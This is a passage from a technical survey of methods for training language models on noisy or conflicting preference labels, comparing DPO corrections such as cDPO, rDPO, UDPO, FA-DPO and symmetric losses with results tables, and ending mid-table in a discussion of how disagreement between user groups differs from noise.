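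When the researchers replaced the annotator with one that checked answers against the solutions, DPO did improve the model. A small β worked best with this annotator because it let the model move far from its starting point. With the unreliable annotator, a small β led to overoptimisation, and only a narrow range of larger values gave any gain. But a large β kept the model close to the errors it had picked up from the demonstrations. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger β didn't protect against the types of noise they tested, so the best setting may depend on the kind of error as well as the amount.

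#### Iterative label refinement

The remedy that Ye and colleagues propose uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead of training the policy on them directly. Each round of *iterative label refinement* has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Let each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen. A model tends to repeat the errors in its own training examples, so it is more likely to improve on examples that are new to it.
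4. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace a demonstration if the annotator prefers the new answer, but change no more than 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the choices in which the annotator is most confident. Then fine-tune a fresh model on the revised dataset.

After four rounds on the maths problems, refinement was 3.8 percentage points ahead of DPO. It also did better in the other three settings, two of which used a 70-billion-parameter model. The small annotator's comparisons were necessary, because replacing demonstrations without them lowered performance. They therefore still contained useful information, even though DPO couldn't use it to produce a better policy.

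Refinement improves the dataset if the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. An annotator can meet this condition on average and still pick the worse answer more than half the time on some kind of problem. On those problems, the annotator would replace good demonstrations with bad ones.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. Over two rounds, refinement kept improving a 70-billion-parameter model, while DPO levelled off. The results most resembled the simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests that people could still judge the answers well in under a minute. The human study supports refinement when the demonstrations are bad, but hardly tests it when the comparisons are bad too.

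The researchers attribute DPO's failure partly to systematic errors, such as faulty reasoning that the small model repeats. That is plausible, but they report no control run with randomly flipped labels at the same noise rate. The overall noise rate, the flawed starting model and the pattern of the errors could each have contributed.

### Estimating the chance of a flip for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* keeps the preference pairs and tries to estimate which labels are wrong. Its method, *flipping-aware DPO* (FA-DPO), gives every pair its own flip probability ε(x) and replaces the usual loss with

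−log[(1 − ε(x))p + ε(x)(1 − p)],

where p is the policy's probability that the response marked as preferred is really the better one. This is the flip formula again, with a separate rate for each pair.

The correction changes how strongly a label influences training. In ordinary DPO, a label has a weight of 1 − p. FA-DPO multiplies this weight by

(1 − 2ε(x))p / [(1 − 2ε(x))p + ε(x)].

Suppose the policy gives a label only a 10% chance of being right. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.9, while FA-DPO reduces this to 0.21 if the estimated flip probability is 20%. At a flip probability of 50%, the weight is zero and the pair has no effect on the policy. Above 50%, the weight is negative, and training pushes the policy towards the response that the annotator rejected.

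A small logistic regression estimates ε(x) from six numbers: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, their log-probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. Training starts with a warm-up for this flip model, then alternates between it and the policy.

The warm-up matters because the labels alone don't determine which response is better. If 74% of labels favour A, then A may be better with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, or B may be better with p = 0.1 and ε = 0.8. The method can choose between the two only if its policy is already mostly right. The paper proves that FA-DPO recovers the right policy if the flip probabilities are known, and that it recovers the flip probabilities if the policy is right. Neither proof covers the real situation, where both are unknown at the start. In a test with 20% flips, leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy from 97–99% to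 77–85%.

#### Results

To simulate errors, the researchers created a random logistic model of the same general form and flipped every pair to which it gave a probability of at least 80%. The local noise rate was therefore 100% on some kinds of pair and zero on the rest. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on two datasets. On HH_Golden, a set of dialogues with a wide gap between preferred and rejected responses, accuracy on clean test pairs was:

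| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| FA-DPO | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

The DPO row is close to what the local noise rate predicts. A policy that learned the reversed order on exactly the affected pairs would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Memorising individual labels could produce similar figures, but this is less likely because each method made only one pass through the data.

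Flipped labels hurt DPO's responses even more than its rankings. With 10% of labels flipped, its win rate against the fine-tuned starting model dropped from 87% to 34%, so training made the policy worse. Gao and colleagues saw this only when half of the labels were wrong. FA-DPO's win rate was 89% at 10% flips and 79% at 40%. DPO's responses held up better on UltraFeedback, where 40% flips reduced its accuracy from 68% to 52% but its win rate only from 67% to 64%. Larger models also benefited from FA-DPO on UltraFeedback. At 40% flips, it raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 56% to 69% and that of Mistral-7B from 35% to 59%.

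These tests favour FA-DPO, because the errors come from the same family of models that it uses to find them. The researchers made the task harder by limiting it to the length features, but the match is still much closer than it would be with real annotators. The results without added flips better indicate how well FA-DPO handles natural errors. On UltraFeedback, it was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method, but its win rate was no higher than DPO's.

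FA-DPO also can't represent the annotators in the example at the start of this section, because its length features are the same whether the longer or the shorter response is better. It can learn that annotators make more mistakes when responses are long or differ greatly in length, but not that they favour the longer response. If annotators always choose the longer response, the loss is smallest when the policy agrees with every label and the estimated flip probability is zero.

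### What each noise model can represent

| Noise model | Highest local noise rate | Can represent | Cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | The same on all pairs | Slips | Errors linked to content |
| Stochastic choice and Gaussian error | Up to 50%, on near-ties | Close calls | A consistent preference for the worse response |
| Similarity, magnitude, margin and hybrid noise | Up to 100% on selected pairs | Systematic misjudgement of hard pairs | Errors outside the chosen features |
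| A small language model | Depends on the model and task | Faulty reasoning and gaps in knowledge | A noise rate that the experimenter sets directly |
| FA-DPO's flip model | Up to 100% | Errors that vary with length, fluency or reward margin | A bias towards longer responses as such |

A language model's errors may be more realistic than scripted ones, but the experimenter has to find out which pairs they affect. With a gold reward, this only requires grouping the pairs by a feature, such as which answer is longer, and counting the wrong labels in each group. A dataset with 10% noise overall could turn out to have 50% in one group. A poor choice of features can hide the pattern, though, because a group that mixes two kinds of pair can have an error rate of 30% even if every label on one kind is wrong.

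## Do training methods designed for noisy labels hold up?

Some methods designed for noisy labels hold up, at least when the wrong labels are random flips, but the benefit varies widely. Two studies trained 3-billion-parameter Llama policies on Anthropic's dialogue data with 40% of the labels flipped. The best-known correction for flips raised DPO's win rate by 0.1 points in one study and 14.6 points in the other. Most remedies change how much each label influences the policy. The rest estimate which labels or annotators are wrong.

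The remedies are easiest to compare in terms of the policy's *margin* z, its implicit reward for the response that the label marks as preferred minus its implicit reward for the other one:

z = β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)].

Then P = σ(z) is the probability the policy gives the label. DPO's loss is ℓ(z) = −log P, and reversing the label changes it to ℓ(−z).

### Softened labels

The simplest remedy, cDPO, treats each label as if it were right with probability 1 − ε:

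(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but the softened loss is lowest at P = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, increasing the margin beyond 1.39 no longer reduces the loss, which limits the damage from memorising a wrong label.

But the formula is also the average DPO loss when each label is flipped with probability ε. Softening therefore weakens the preferences in a dataset exactly as a second round of flips would. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, training with cDPO at ε = 0.2 is equivalent on average to training with DPO on a dataset with 32% noise (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). With 40% noise and ε = 0.4, the equivalent noise is 48%, which preserves the order of the responses but leaves almost no preference strength.

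### A loss that is right on average

The rDPO method of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues works in the opposite direction and subtracts the second term:

ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

If ε is the true flip probability, this loss is *unbiased*: averaged over the flips, it equals the DPO loss on the correct label. To see why, let z be the margin in favour of the correct label. The annotator supplies that label with probability 1 − ε and the reversed one with probability ε, so the average loss is

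(1 − ε)ℓ̃(z) + εℓ̃(−z)

= [(1 − ε)²ℓ(z) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) + ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − ε²ℓ(z)] / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(z) / (1 − 2ε)

= ℓ(z),

because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε.

The drawback is higher variance. At ε = 0.4, the two terms have weights of 3 and −2. Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the loss simplifies to ℓ(z) − 2z. DPO pulls the margin towards the label with a force of 1 − P, which never exceeds 1. The extra term adds 2 to that force for every label, right or wrong. Over many labels, the extra pulls cancel by the right amount, but most datasets have only one label per pair, so nothing cancels within a pair and a wrong label pulls the margin the wrong way with a force between 2 and 3.

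For any pair, the variance that flips add to the pull is 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as large under rDPO as under DPO, or 25 times at ε = 0.4. The required number of labels grows by the same factor. The correction removes the bias but can't restore the information the flips destroyed. The term −2z also has no lower limit, so a policy that can memorise individual labels can always lower its loss by fitting the wrong ones more firmly.

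### Limiting the pull of a single label

Nishimori and colleagues avoid both the negative term and the need to know ε. They use *symmetric losses*, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. With flips, the average of such a loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

Label flips shrink and shift the loss but don't change which policy minimises it. The main example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−z) = 1 − P. The size of its gradient with respect to z is P(1 − P), which is largest when the policy is undecided and shrinks when the policy strongly disagrees with the label. Labels therefore have little effect on a policy that strongly disagrees with them, which limits the harm from wrong labels but also makes correct labels less effective at fixing a policy that is confidently wrong.

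Symmetric losses recover the order of two responses but not the strength of the preference. If 51% of labels favour A, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of only 0.04, while the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, is lowest when the policy prefers A with probability 1. In practice, training ends long before the policy reaches that point.

Several methods with different names turn out to be close relatives of the sigmoid loss:

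- *ROPO* adds the sigmoid loss to DPO's. With the setting that Nishimori and colleagues took from its original paper, the sigmoid part has 14 times the weight of the DPO part.
- *Dr. DPO* minimises −t · log(average of exp(−ℓ(z)/t)), where t is a setting. The name stands for distributionally robust, which suggests training for the worst case, but the formula gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. With t = 1 it simplifies to −log(average P). Over a whole dataset, the policy that minimises this also minimises the sigmoid loss.
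- *UDPO* comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. Apart from a constant, its loss is −log[(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)]. This is the correction from the Atari experiments, where ε was 5%, and it is what FA-DPO would use if every pair had the same flip probability.

The table shows how strongly each loss pulls the margin towards the label at different values of P, the probability the policy gives that label. Losses that require a flip probability use 40%. Only the proportions within a row matter, because the learning rate can make up for differences in scale.

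| Loss | P = 0.9 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.1 | P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| cDPO | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.90 | 2.99 |
| Sigmoid | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| ROPO | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| UDPO | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO all make their largest updates on the labels to which the policy assigns the lowest probability. Once the policy is mostly right, the wrong labels are in this group.

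Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating ε does no harm with UDPO, and they suggest a default that corresponds to 44% noise. The proof assumes that one response in each pair is certainly better. When the choice between responses is close, an overestimate does harm, because with that default the loss pushes the policy towards certainty whenever more than about 56% of the labels for a pair agree.

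### The symmetric-loss study

Nishimori and colleagues trained each policy for one pass over 20,000 pairs with β = 0.1. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, and they tested only ROPO's loss, without its filtering steps. The win rates on Anthropic HH, with standard deviations, were:

| Loss | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 ± 1.4 | 81.8 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 1.3 | 79.6 ± 1.1 | 4.9 |
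| cDPO | 84.3 ± 1.3 | 80.8 ± 1.8 | 80.6 ± 1.2 | 79.7 ± 1.5 | 4.6 |
| rDPO | 84.4 ± 1.4 | 81.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.1 | 79.7 ± 1.5 | 4.7 |
| ROPO | 86.3 ± 0.8 | 83.6 ± 1.1 | 82.8 ± 1.2 | 81.2 ± 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Ramp | 85.5 ± 1.1 | 85.1 ± 1.3 | 82.4 ± 2.2 | 79.7 ± 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 83.9 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 | 3.7 |

The ramp loss is another symmetric loss, a straight line cut off at 0 and 1.

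At 40% flips, ROPO beat DPO by 1.6 points, but it had already led by 1.8 points without any added flips. Its curve is higher than DPO's and no flatter. The sigmoid loss led by 1.3 points at the start and 2.5 at the end, so about half of its final advantage had nothing to do with the flips. On UltraFeedback, the curves differ more in slope:

| Loss | No added flips | 40% | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
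| DPO | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 55.5 ± 1.5 | 4.8 |
| cDPO | 60.2 ± 1.5 | 54.4 ± 1.1 | 5.8 |
| rDPO | 60.4 ± 1.4 | 55.2 ± 1.3 | 5.2 |
| ROPO | 62.9 ± 1.9 | 58.4 ± 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Ramp | 61.2 ± 1.3 | 59.5 ± 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Sigmoid | 63.3 ± 1.0 | 60.7 ± 1.3 | 2.6 |

A higher starting point may reflect robustness, because the original human labels in HH contain errors. It may also mean that the loss suits the task or the learning rate better. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

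The total drops of DPO and the sigmoid loss differ by 1.2 points on HH and 2.2 points on UltraFeedback, with a standard error of 0.8 points in both cases. These standard errors leave out the variation from retraining, so the advantage in slope is doubtful on HH and likely but unproven on UltraFeedback.

Symmetric losses did much better at picking the larger of two handwritten digits. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 58.3% with the ordinary logistic loss, 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and 70.8% with the ramp loss, and no standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points. Without added flips, the three were within 2.4 points of one another. The digit network made a hundred passes through the data, which gave it far more opportunity to memorise wrong labels than the text policies had. Limiting the influence of each label may therefore help most when training would otherwise memorise the wrong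 ones.

Symmetry alone isn't enough. The *unhinged* loss, 1 − z, is symmetric too, but its gradient with respect to z is the same size for every label. It scored only 77.7% without added label flips and 61.6% with 40% of labels flipped.

Nishimori and colleagues also extend their proof to annotators who err more in one direction than the other, such as someone who favours GPT-4's answers over those of an older model. They point out that swapping the two responses in a pair also swaps the label, so the two error rates average out. But the proof requires both rates to be below one half. Someone who always picks GPT-4's answer mislabels every pair in which the other answer is better, and no symmetric loss can correct that. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover errors that depend on the content of a pair.

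### Larger gains in two other studies

Wang and colleagues trained a Llama policy of the same size for three passes, also on Anthropic dialogues, and on TL;DR summaries. GPT-5 compared its responses with those of the fine-tuned starting policy:

| Method | Dialogue, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Summaries, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
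| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

On dialogue, flipping labels lowered DPO's score by 15.6 points and rDPO's by only 3.6, so rDPO was clearly less sensitive to noise. On summaries, rDPO ended 21.2 points ahead of DPO, but it was already 13.7 points ahead before the researchers flipped any labels. UDPO scored highest on dialogue, but with 40% of labels flipped it led rDPO by only 1.2 points, which is close to the standard error of each score (about 1.1 points with 1,000 test prompts).

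Qu and colleagues compared several methods directly with DPO. They trained Llama-2-7B policies on the same flipped labels, and GPT-5.1 judged the responses to 800 test prompts, with ties allowed. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each method beat DPO minus the percentage on which it lost:

| Method | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
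| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| rDPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Dr. DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 | +40 | +44 | +24 |
| DPO with each pair weighted by P | +44 | +53 | +37 | +45 | +49 | +20 |
| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

PACMR-DPO is their own method, described below. Weighting each pair by P gives DPO the same gradient as the sigmoid loss, as long as training treats the weight as fixed. This simple version scores very close to Dr. DPO, especially on summaries, as expected from the formulas.

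None of the three studies gives a reason to use cDPO. It performed about as well as DPO in two of them and clearly worse in the third.

The results for rDPO are harder to reconcile. More passes through the data would make DPO more vulnerable to noisy labels and could explain part of the gap between Nishimori's study and Wang's. But Qu and colleagues made only one pass, and rDPO still beat DPO. The symmetric-loss study may also have a flaw. The formula for rDPO in its appendix adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it, and code that followed this formula would have trained a rescaled cDPO. That would explain why rDPO and cDPO scored so similarly. But the error may be only a misprint, since the appendix's formula for cDPO is also wrong, and the code can't have followed that one. It would have reversed every label in the runs without added flips, where cDPO did as well as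 DPO.

In RLHF, correcting the reward model's loss may help less. Wang and colleagues applied rDPO's correction to reward models and used each model to pick the best of 20 responses. Averaged over both tasks and all noise levels, the win rate with the Llama model rose only from 75.5% to 75.7%. With their own loss, it reached 79.4%. They also trained a smaller policy with reinforcement learning on the dialogue data. With 40% of the labels flipped, training with the ordinary reward model made the policy slightly worse, with a win rate of 48.5%, while training with their loss led to a win rate of 56.5%.

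### Training for the worst case

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, take the idea of a worst case more literally. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a soft score q for each pair, the estimated probability that A is better than B. One way to get it is to ask a language model the same question several times. Training then replaces q with the least favourable value within a certain distance:

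- q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if the policy currently favours A,
- q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if it currently favours B,

cut off at 0 and 1. The setting ρ controls the distance. If q is exactly 0 or 1, the distance is zero and the method is identical to DPO, so it does nothing for ordinary yes-or-no labels.

The adjustment makes the policy cautious on ambiguous pairs. With ρ = 0.1, the range of possible values includes one half whenever q is between about 35% and 65%, and the loss is then lowest when the policy has no preference. Flips move q toward 50%, so pairs with a clear preference can fall between these limits. With 30% flips, a true score of 87% becomes 65% (0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.13), and DPO-PRO starts to treat the pair as a tie.

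This may explain the results on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset:

| Method | No added flips | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO lost to both alternatives with no flips and with 30% flips, and won only with 60%. At 60%, every preference in the dataset points the wrong way, so a method can win just by learning less. The researchers also scored the responses with the reward model that had supplied the true preferences. On that measure, with no flips, DPO-PRO beat both alternatives for the two smaller values of ρ, but it still lost with 30% flips.

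DPO-PRO did better on the task it was designed for. An Indian non-profit, ARMMAN, can call only 210 of 2,100 mothers each week, and the policy turns instructions such as "focus on young mothers with low income" into a reward function for choosing whom to call. With 30% of the labels flipped, the average reward, measured with reward functions written by people, was 5,707 for DPO and between 5,791 and 5,905 for DPO-PRO. However, DPO scored only 5,465 without flips. Kim, Verma and colleagues suggest that the added noise may have prevented overfitting to labels that were already unreliable. Because flipping labels improved DPO's score, this task is a poor test of robustness to flips.

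### Finding the wrong labels

RIME, the robot-control method that struggled with some kinds of structured noise, keeps labels that are plausible under the current reward model, reverses extremely implausible ones and discards those in between. The full version of ROPO alternates between training with its loss and filtering out suspect pairs, and generates new responses to replace some of the discarded data. Like FA-DPO, such methods depend on a model that is already mostly right.

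Qu and colleagues measured how well this kind of sorting works. In PACMR-DPO, a small network gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, based on the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses. Training such a network normally requires some correct labels. Instead, the researchers translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and reward the network for weights that lead the policy to prefer the same response before and after translation.

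The average weights show how much the network could tell:

| Task and flip rate | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Flipped labels' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Summaries, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| Dialogue, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Dialogue, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, weighting helped about as much as halving the noise rate. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the network could hardly distinguish flipped labels from correct ones, and PACMR-DPO did no better than Dr. DPO. Sorting labels therefore works best when noise is moderate, and it helps least on the steep part of the degradation curve, where improvement is most needed.

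The consistency check can miss biases that the policy has learned from its annotators. For example, a policy that always prefers the longer response will usually make the same choice after translation.

#### Judging the annotators

If the dataset records who supplied each label, a method can pool evidence across all of an annotator's labels. RE-PO, a method for language models, alternates between two estimates. Suppose annotator k is right with probability c. The probability that a particular label from k is correct is then

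w = cP / [cP + (1 − c)(1 − P)].

The average of w over all of k's labels gives a new estimate of c, and the policy trains on each label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w. For example, suppose the policy gives a label a 20% chance of being correct. If the annotator is right 90% of the time, w is 69% and the method keeps the label. If the annotator is right only 60% of the time, w is 27% and the method effectively reverses it.

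With a single annotator, the two steps amount to fitting UDPO's loss while estimating ε from the data. The benefit therefore depends on how much annotators differ and whether each provides enough labels to be judged by. It also depends on whether disagreement reflects carelessness, because a method like this can mistake a minority's preferences for errors.

Xue and colleagues, who built the pool of 100 scripted annotators with different faults, keep the reward model's internal representation close to a fixed distribution to limit how much inconsistent labels can distort it. They then combine several reward models, giving more weight to the more confident ones. The method doesn't rate annotators, so it works without knowing who supplied which label, but it can't use that information when it is available.

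*PrefMoE* comes closer to real conditions because it flips some of the labels that crowdworkers gave on simulated robot tasks. The ranking of methods changes with the noise rate, so a comparison at one noise rate can't identify the best method in general, even for a single task.

### How the tests favour the methods

Most of these experiments flip every label with the same probability, which is the assumption behind rDPO, UDPO and the proof for symmetric losses. Ye and colleagues found that rDPO was no better than DPO when the errors came from small language models.

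Wang and colleagues did try errors that were more likely when the two responses had similar rewards. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and an average noise rate of 40%, these were the win rates on dialogue:

| Method | Random flips | More errors on similar responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| rDPO | 68.1 | 63.7 |
| UDPO | 73.0 | 68.0 |

The corrected losses kept most of their advantage, although their performance dropped more than DPO's. This is encouraging for pairs where the two responses are close in quality, but it doesn't show what happens when annotators consistently prefer the worse response on some kind of pair.

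In the symmetric-loss study, cDPO and rDPO also received the true flip rate, which nobody knows for a real dataset. Wang and colleagues instead tried three settings for each robust method at every noise level and reported the best. This is fairer to methods that need tuning, but it gave ordinary DPO only one attempt. If each score has a standard error of 1.1 points, picking the best of three equally good settings raises the result by about one point on average. That is small compared with the 14.6 points between rDPO and DPO, but about as large as UDPO's lead over rDPO.

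Tuning a method on real data also requires deciding which labels to trust for the comparison. Held-out labels with random flips can work, because on average the flips don't change which of two reward models scores higher. But they multiply the difference in accuracy by 1 − 2ε. At 40% flips, a true difference of 5 points becomes 1 point, and detecting it reliably could take up to about 20,000 held-out pairs, as many as Nishimori and colleagues used for training. If the errors are systematic, more pairs don't help, because the setting that best reproduces the annotators' mistakes scores highest on the held-out labels.

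## How does disagreement between user groups differ from noise?

When user groups disagree, no single response is best for everyone, whereas random errors leave the best response unchanged. The pooled labels on a pair can look identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from them whether a training method is correcting mistakes or overruling a minority.

### One share of labels, three explanations

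Suppose 60% of users choose response A over response B nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose B nine times in ten. A then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the pooled labels. A uniform population that always favours A would produce the same 58% if random flips reversed 42% of its labels. Collecting more pooled labels would give a more precise estimate of the 58%, but it would not show which population produced it.

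Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out everything that such a figure could mean. In their model, an annotator may also have no preference, and must then choose at random if the form has no "neither" option. The 58% therefore also fits a population in which 16% always want A and 84% don't care. Ghafouri and colleagues say that labels from annotators with no preference carry no signal, and that researchers don't yet have tools to recognise them.

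| Population | A's share of labels | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, 42% flips | 58% | 49% | 49% | A |
| Two groups, 60% and 40% | 58% | 49% | 18% | Depends on the user |
| 16% want A, 84% don't care | 58% | 49% | 42% | A, though it matters to few |

### What extra data can show

Repeated labels distinguish the three cases. People contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another if the disagreement is random, and less often if it comes from lasting differences. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates measures exactly how much annotators' preferences vary. For the two groups in the table, the gap is 31 percentage points. Adding a "no preference" option then shows how many people were choosing at random.

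Several labels from one user on different pairs can also help distinguish group disagreement from noise. Suppose A is a short answer and B is a long one, and a second pair offers the same choice. In the two-group population, a user picks the same length both times in 82% of cases, compared with 51% with random flips. Annotator identities are useful because they let researchers link labels from the same user. A name attached to a single label adds little unless the researcher also knows something about the person that predicts their preferences.

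*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result that unlinked comparisons can't identify types of annotator, and that this requires rankings of three or more responses, which link several comparisons by one person. However, in a toy experiment in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a model recovered the preferences of two annotators from labels that didn't show who had supplied them. The researchers had specified in the model that there were two annotators and how each one chose.

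Such a model can work because labels on many pairs contain more information than labels on a single pair. If three equally large groups rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the labels. Randomly flipping labels from a single gold reward can't produce this cycle if the flip rate is below 50%. But many conflicts between groups produce no cycle, and a single person's choices can also be circular.

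Repeated labels don't always reveal noise, because annotators who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, making a random choice look like a firm preference. An annotator who always picks the longer answer out of haste is also consistent, and Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that all lasting disagreement reflects values worth preserving. They tested their method only on synthetic data built to match their theorems, with 512 ordinary labels per question and up to 64 repeats, while most datasets have a single label per pair.

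### Removing noise can remove a minority

Conflicting labels can come from noise or from disagreement between users, and methods for noisy labels assume they come from noise. When 58% of labels favour A, UDPO with its default setting would push the policy towards always giving A, even if 40% of users want B.

Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability can go further and reverse the minority's labels. Suppose the policy gives A a 90% chance of being the better response, and an annotator from the smaller group labels only pairs like this one, choosing B nine times in ten. RE-PO, which estimates how often each annotator is right, might start at 50%. Its first update would lower the estimate to 18%, and its second to 9%. It would then count each of this annotator's labels for B as a label for A, with a weight of 99%, which would train the policy toward the majority's preference.

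Giving each annotator a separate reliability doesn't solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls this approach common but notes that it reduces all differences between annotators to one number that is the same in every context. One number can represent how careless someone is, but not that they like short emails and detailed recipes.

### Pooling also takes a side

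Leaving the labels alone isn't neutral either. Let A be worth 2 to group one, which makes up 60% of users, and 0 to group two. Let B be worth 0 to group one and 4 to group two. With stochastic choice at τ = 1, group one chooses A with probability σ(2) = 88% and group two with probability σ(−4) = 2%, so A wins about 54% of the labels. Three reasonable objectives lead to three different policies:

| Objective | Policy | Value to group one | Value to group two | Average |
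|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of labels | Always A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Highest average value | Always B | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | A two thirds of the time | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A reward model fitted to these labels scores A higher, so ordinary training favours the first policy unless something else prevents this. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF are designed to produce the third policy.

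If the annotators chose more randomly, at a temperature above τ ≈ 1.5, B would win most of the labels instead, because group one's weaker preference for A would produce many more choices of B. At low temperatures, a slight preference and a strong one yield the same label, so the labels carry no information about how much each user cares.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as *distortion*, the best achievable average value divided by the average that the trained policy achieves, for the least favourable population. Always giving A in the example produces a ratio of 1.6/1.2 = 1.33. If values lie between 0 and 1 and each user supplies one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

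(1/(2τ)) × (1 + e^(−1/τ)) / (1 − e^(−1/τ)).

At τ = 0.2 this comes to 2.5, so every method has some population for which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average. RLHF and DPO have a worse guarantee, because their distortion can reach about 1/τ when τ is small and can grow exponentially with 1/τ when training must also keep the policy close to the reference.

The last two rows of the table depend on values being comparable across people, so that 4 for one user is twice as much as 2 for another. Users' choices can't show whether this is true. If group two's values and temperature were both halved, its labels would be the same, but A would then have the highest average (1.2 against 0.8). Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every user the same scale and temperature, which amounts to treating consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences.

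Maximising the reward of the worst-off group also requires the groups' rewards to share a zero point. Adding 10 to both of group two's values changes no label and leaves B with the higher average, but group one is then always worse off, so always choosing A is the best policy under this objective. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' rewards avoid this dependence on arbitrary constants. They take this as an argument against maximising the minimum.

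### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two responses, ordinary preference learning doesn't follow the majority either. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse what a reward model learns when the labels depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the annotator's choice but isn't in the model's input. This includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and any random error they made.

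They prove that the learned reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats a randomly chosen alternative. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, every response a satisfies

sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of p(a, c),

where c runs over all responses and p(a, c) is the share of labels that favour a over c. The right side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a higher Borda count means a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

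One of their examples has three responses, here called X, Y and Z, and users who always choose what they value more:

| Response | Value | Average value | Share of labels won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
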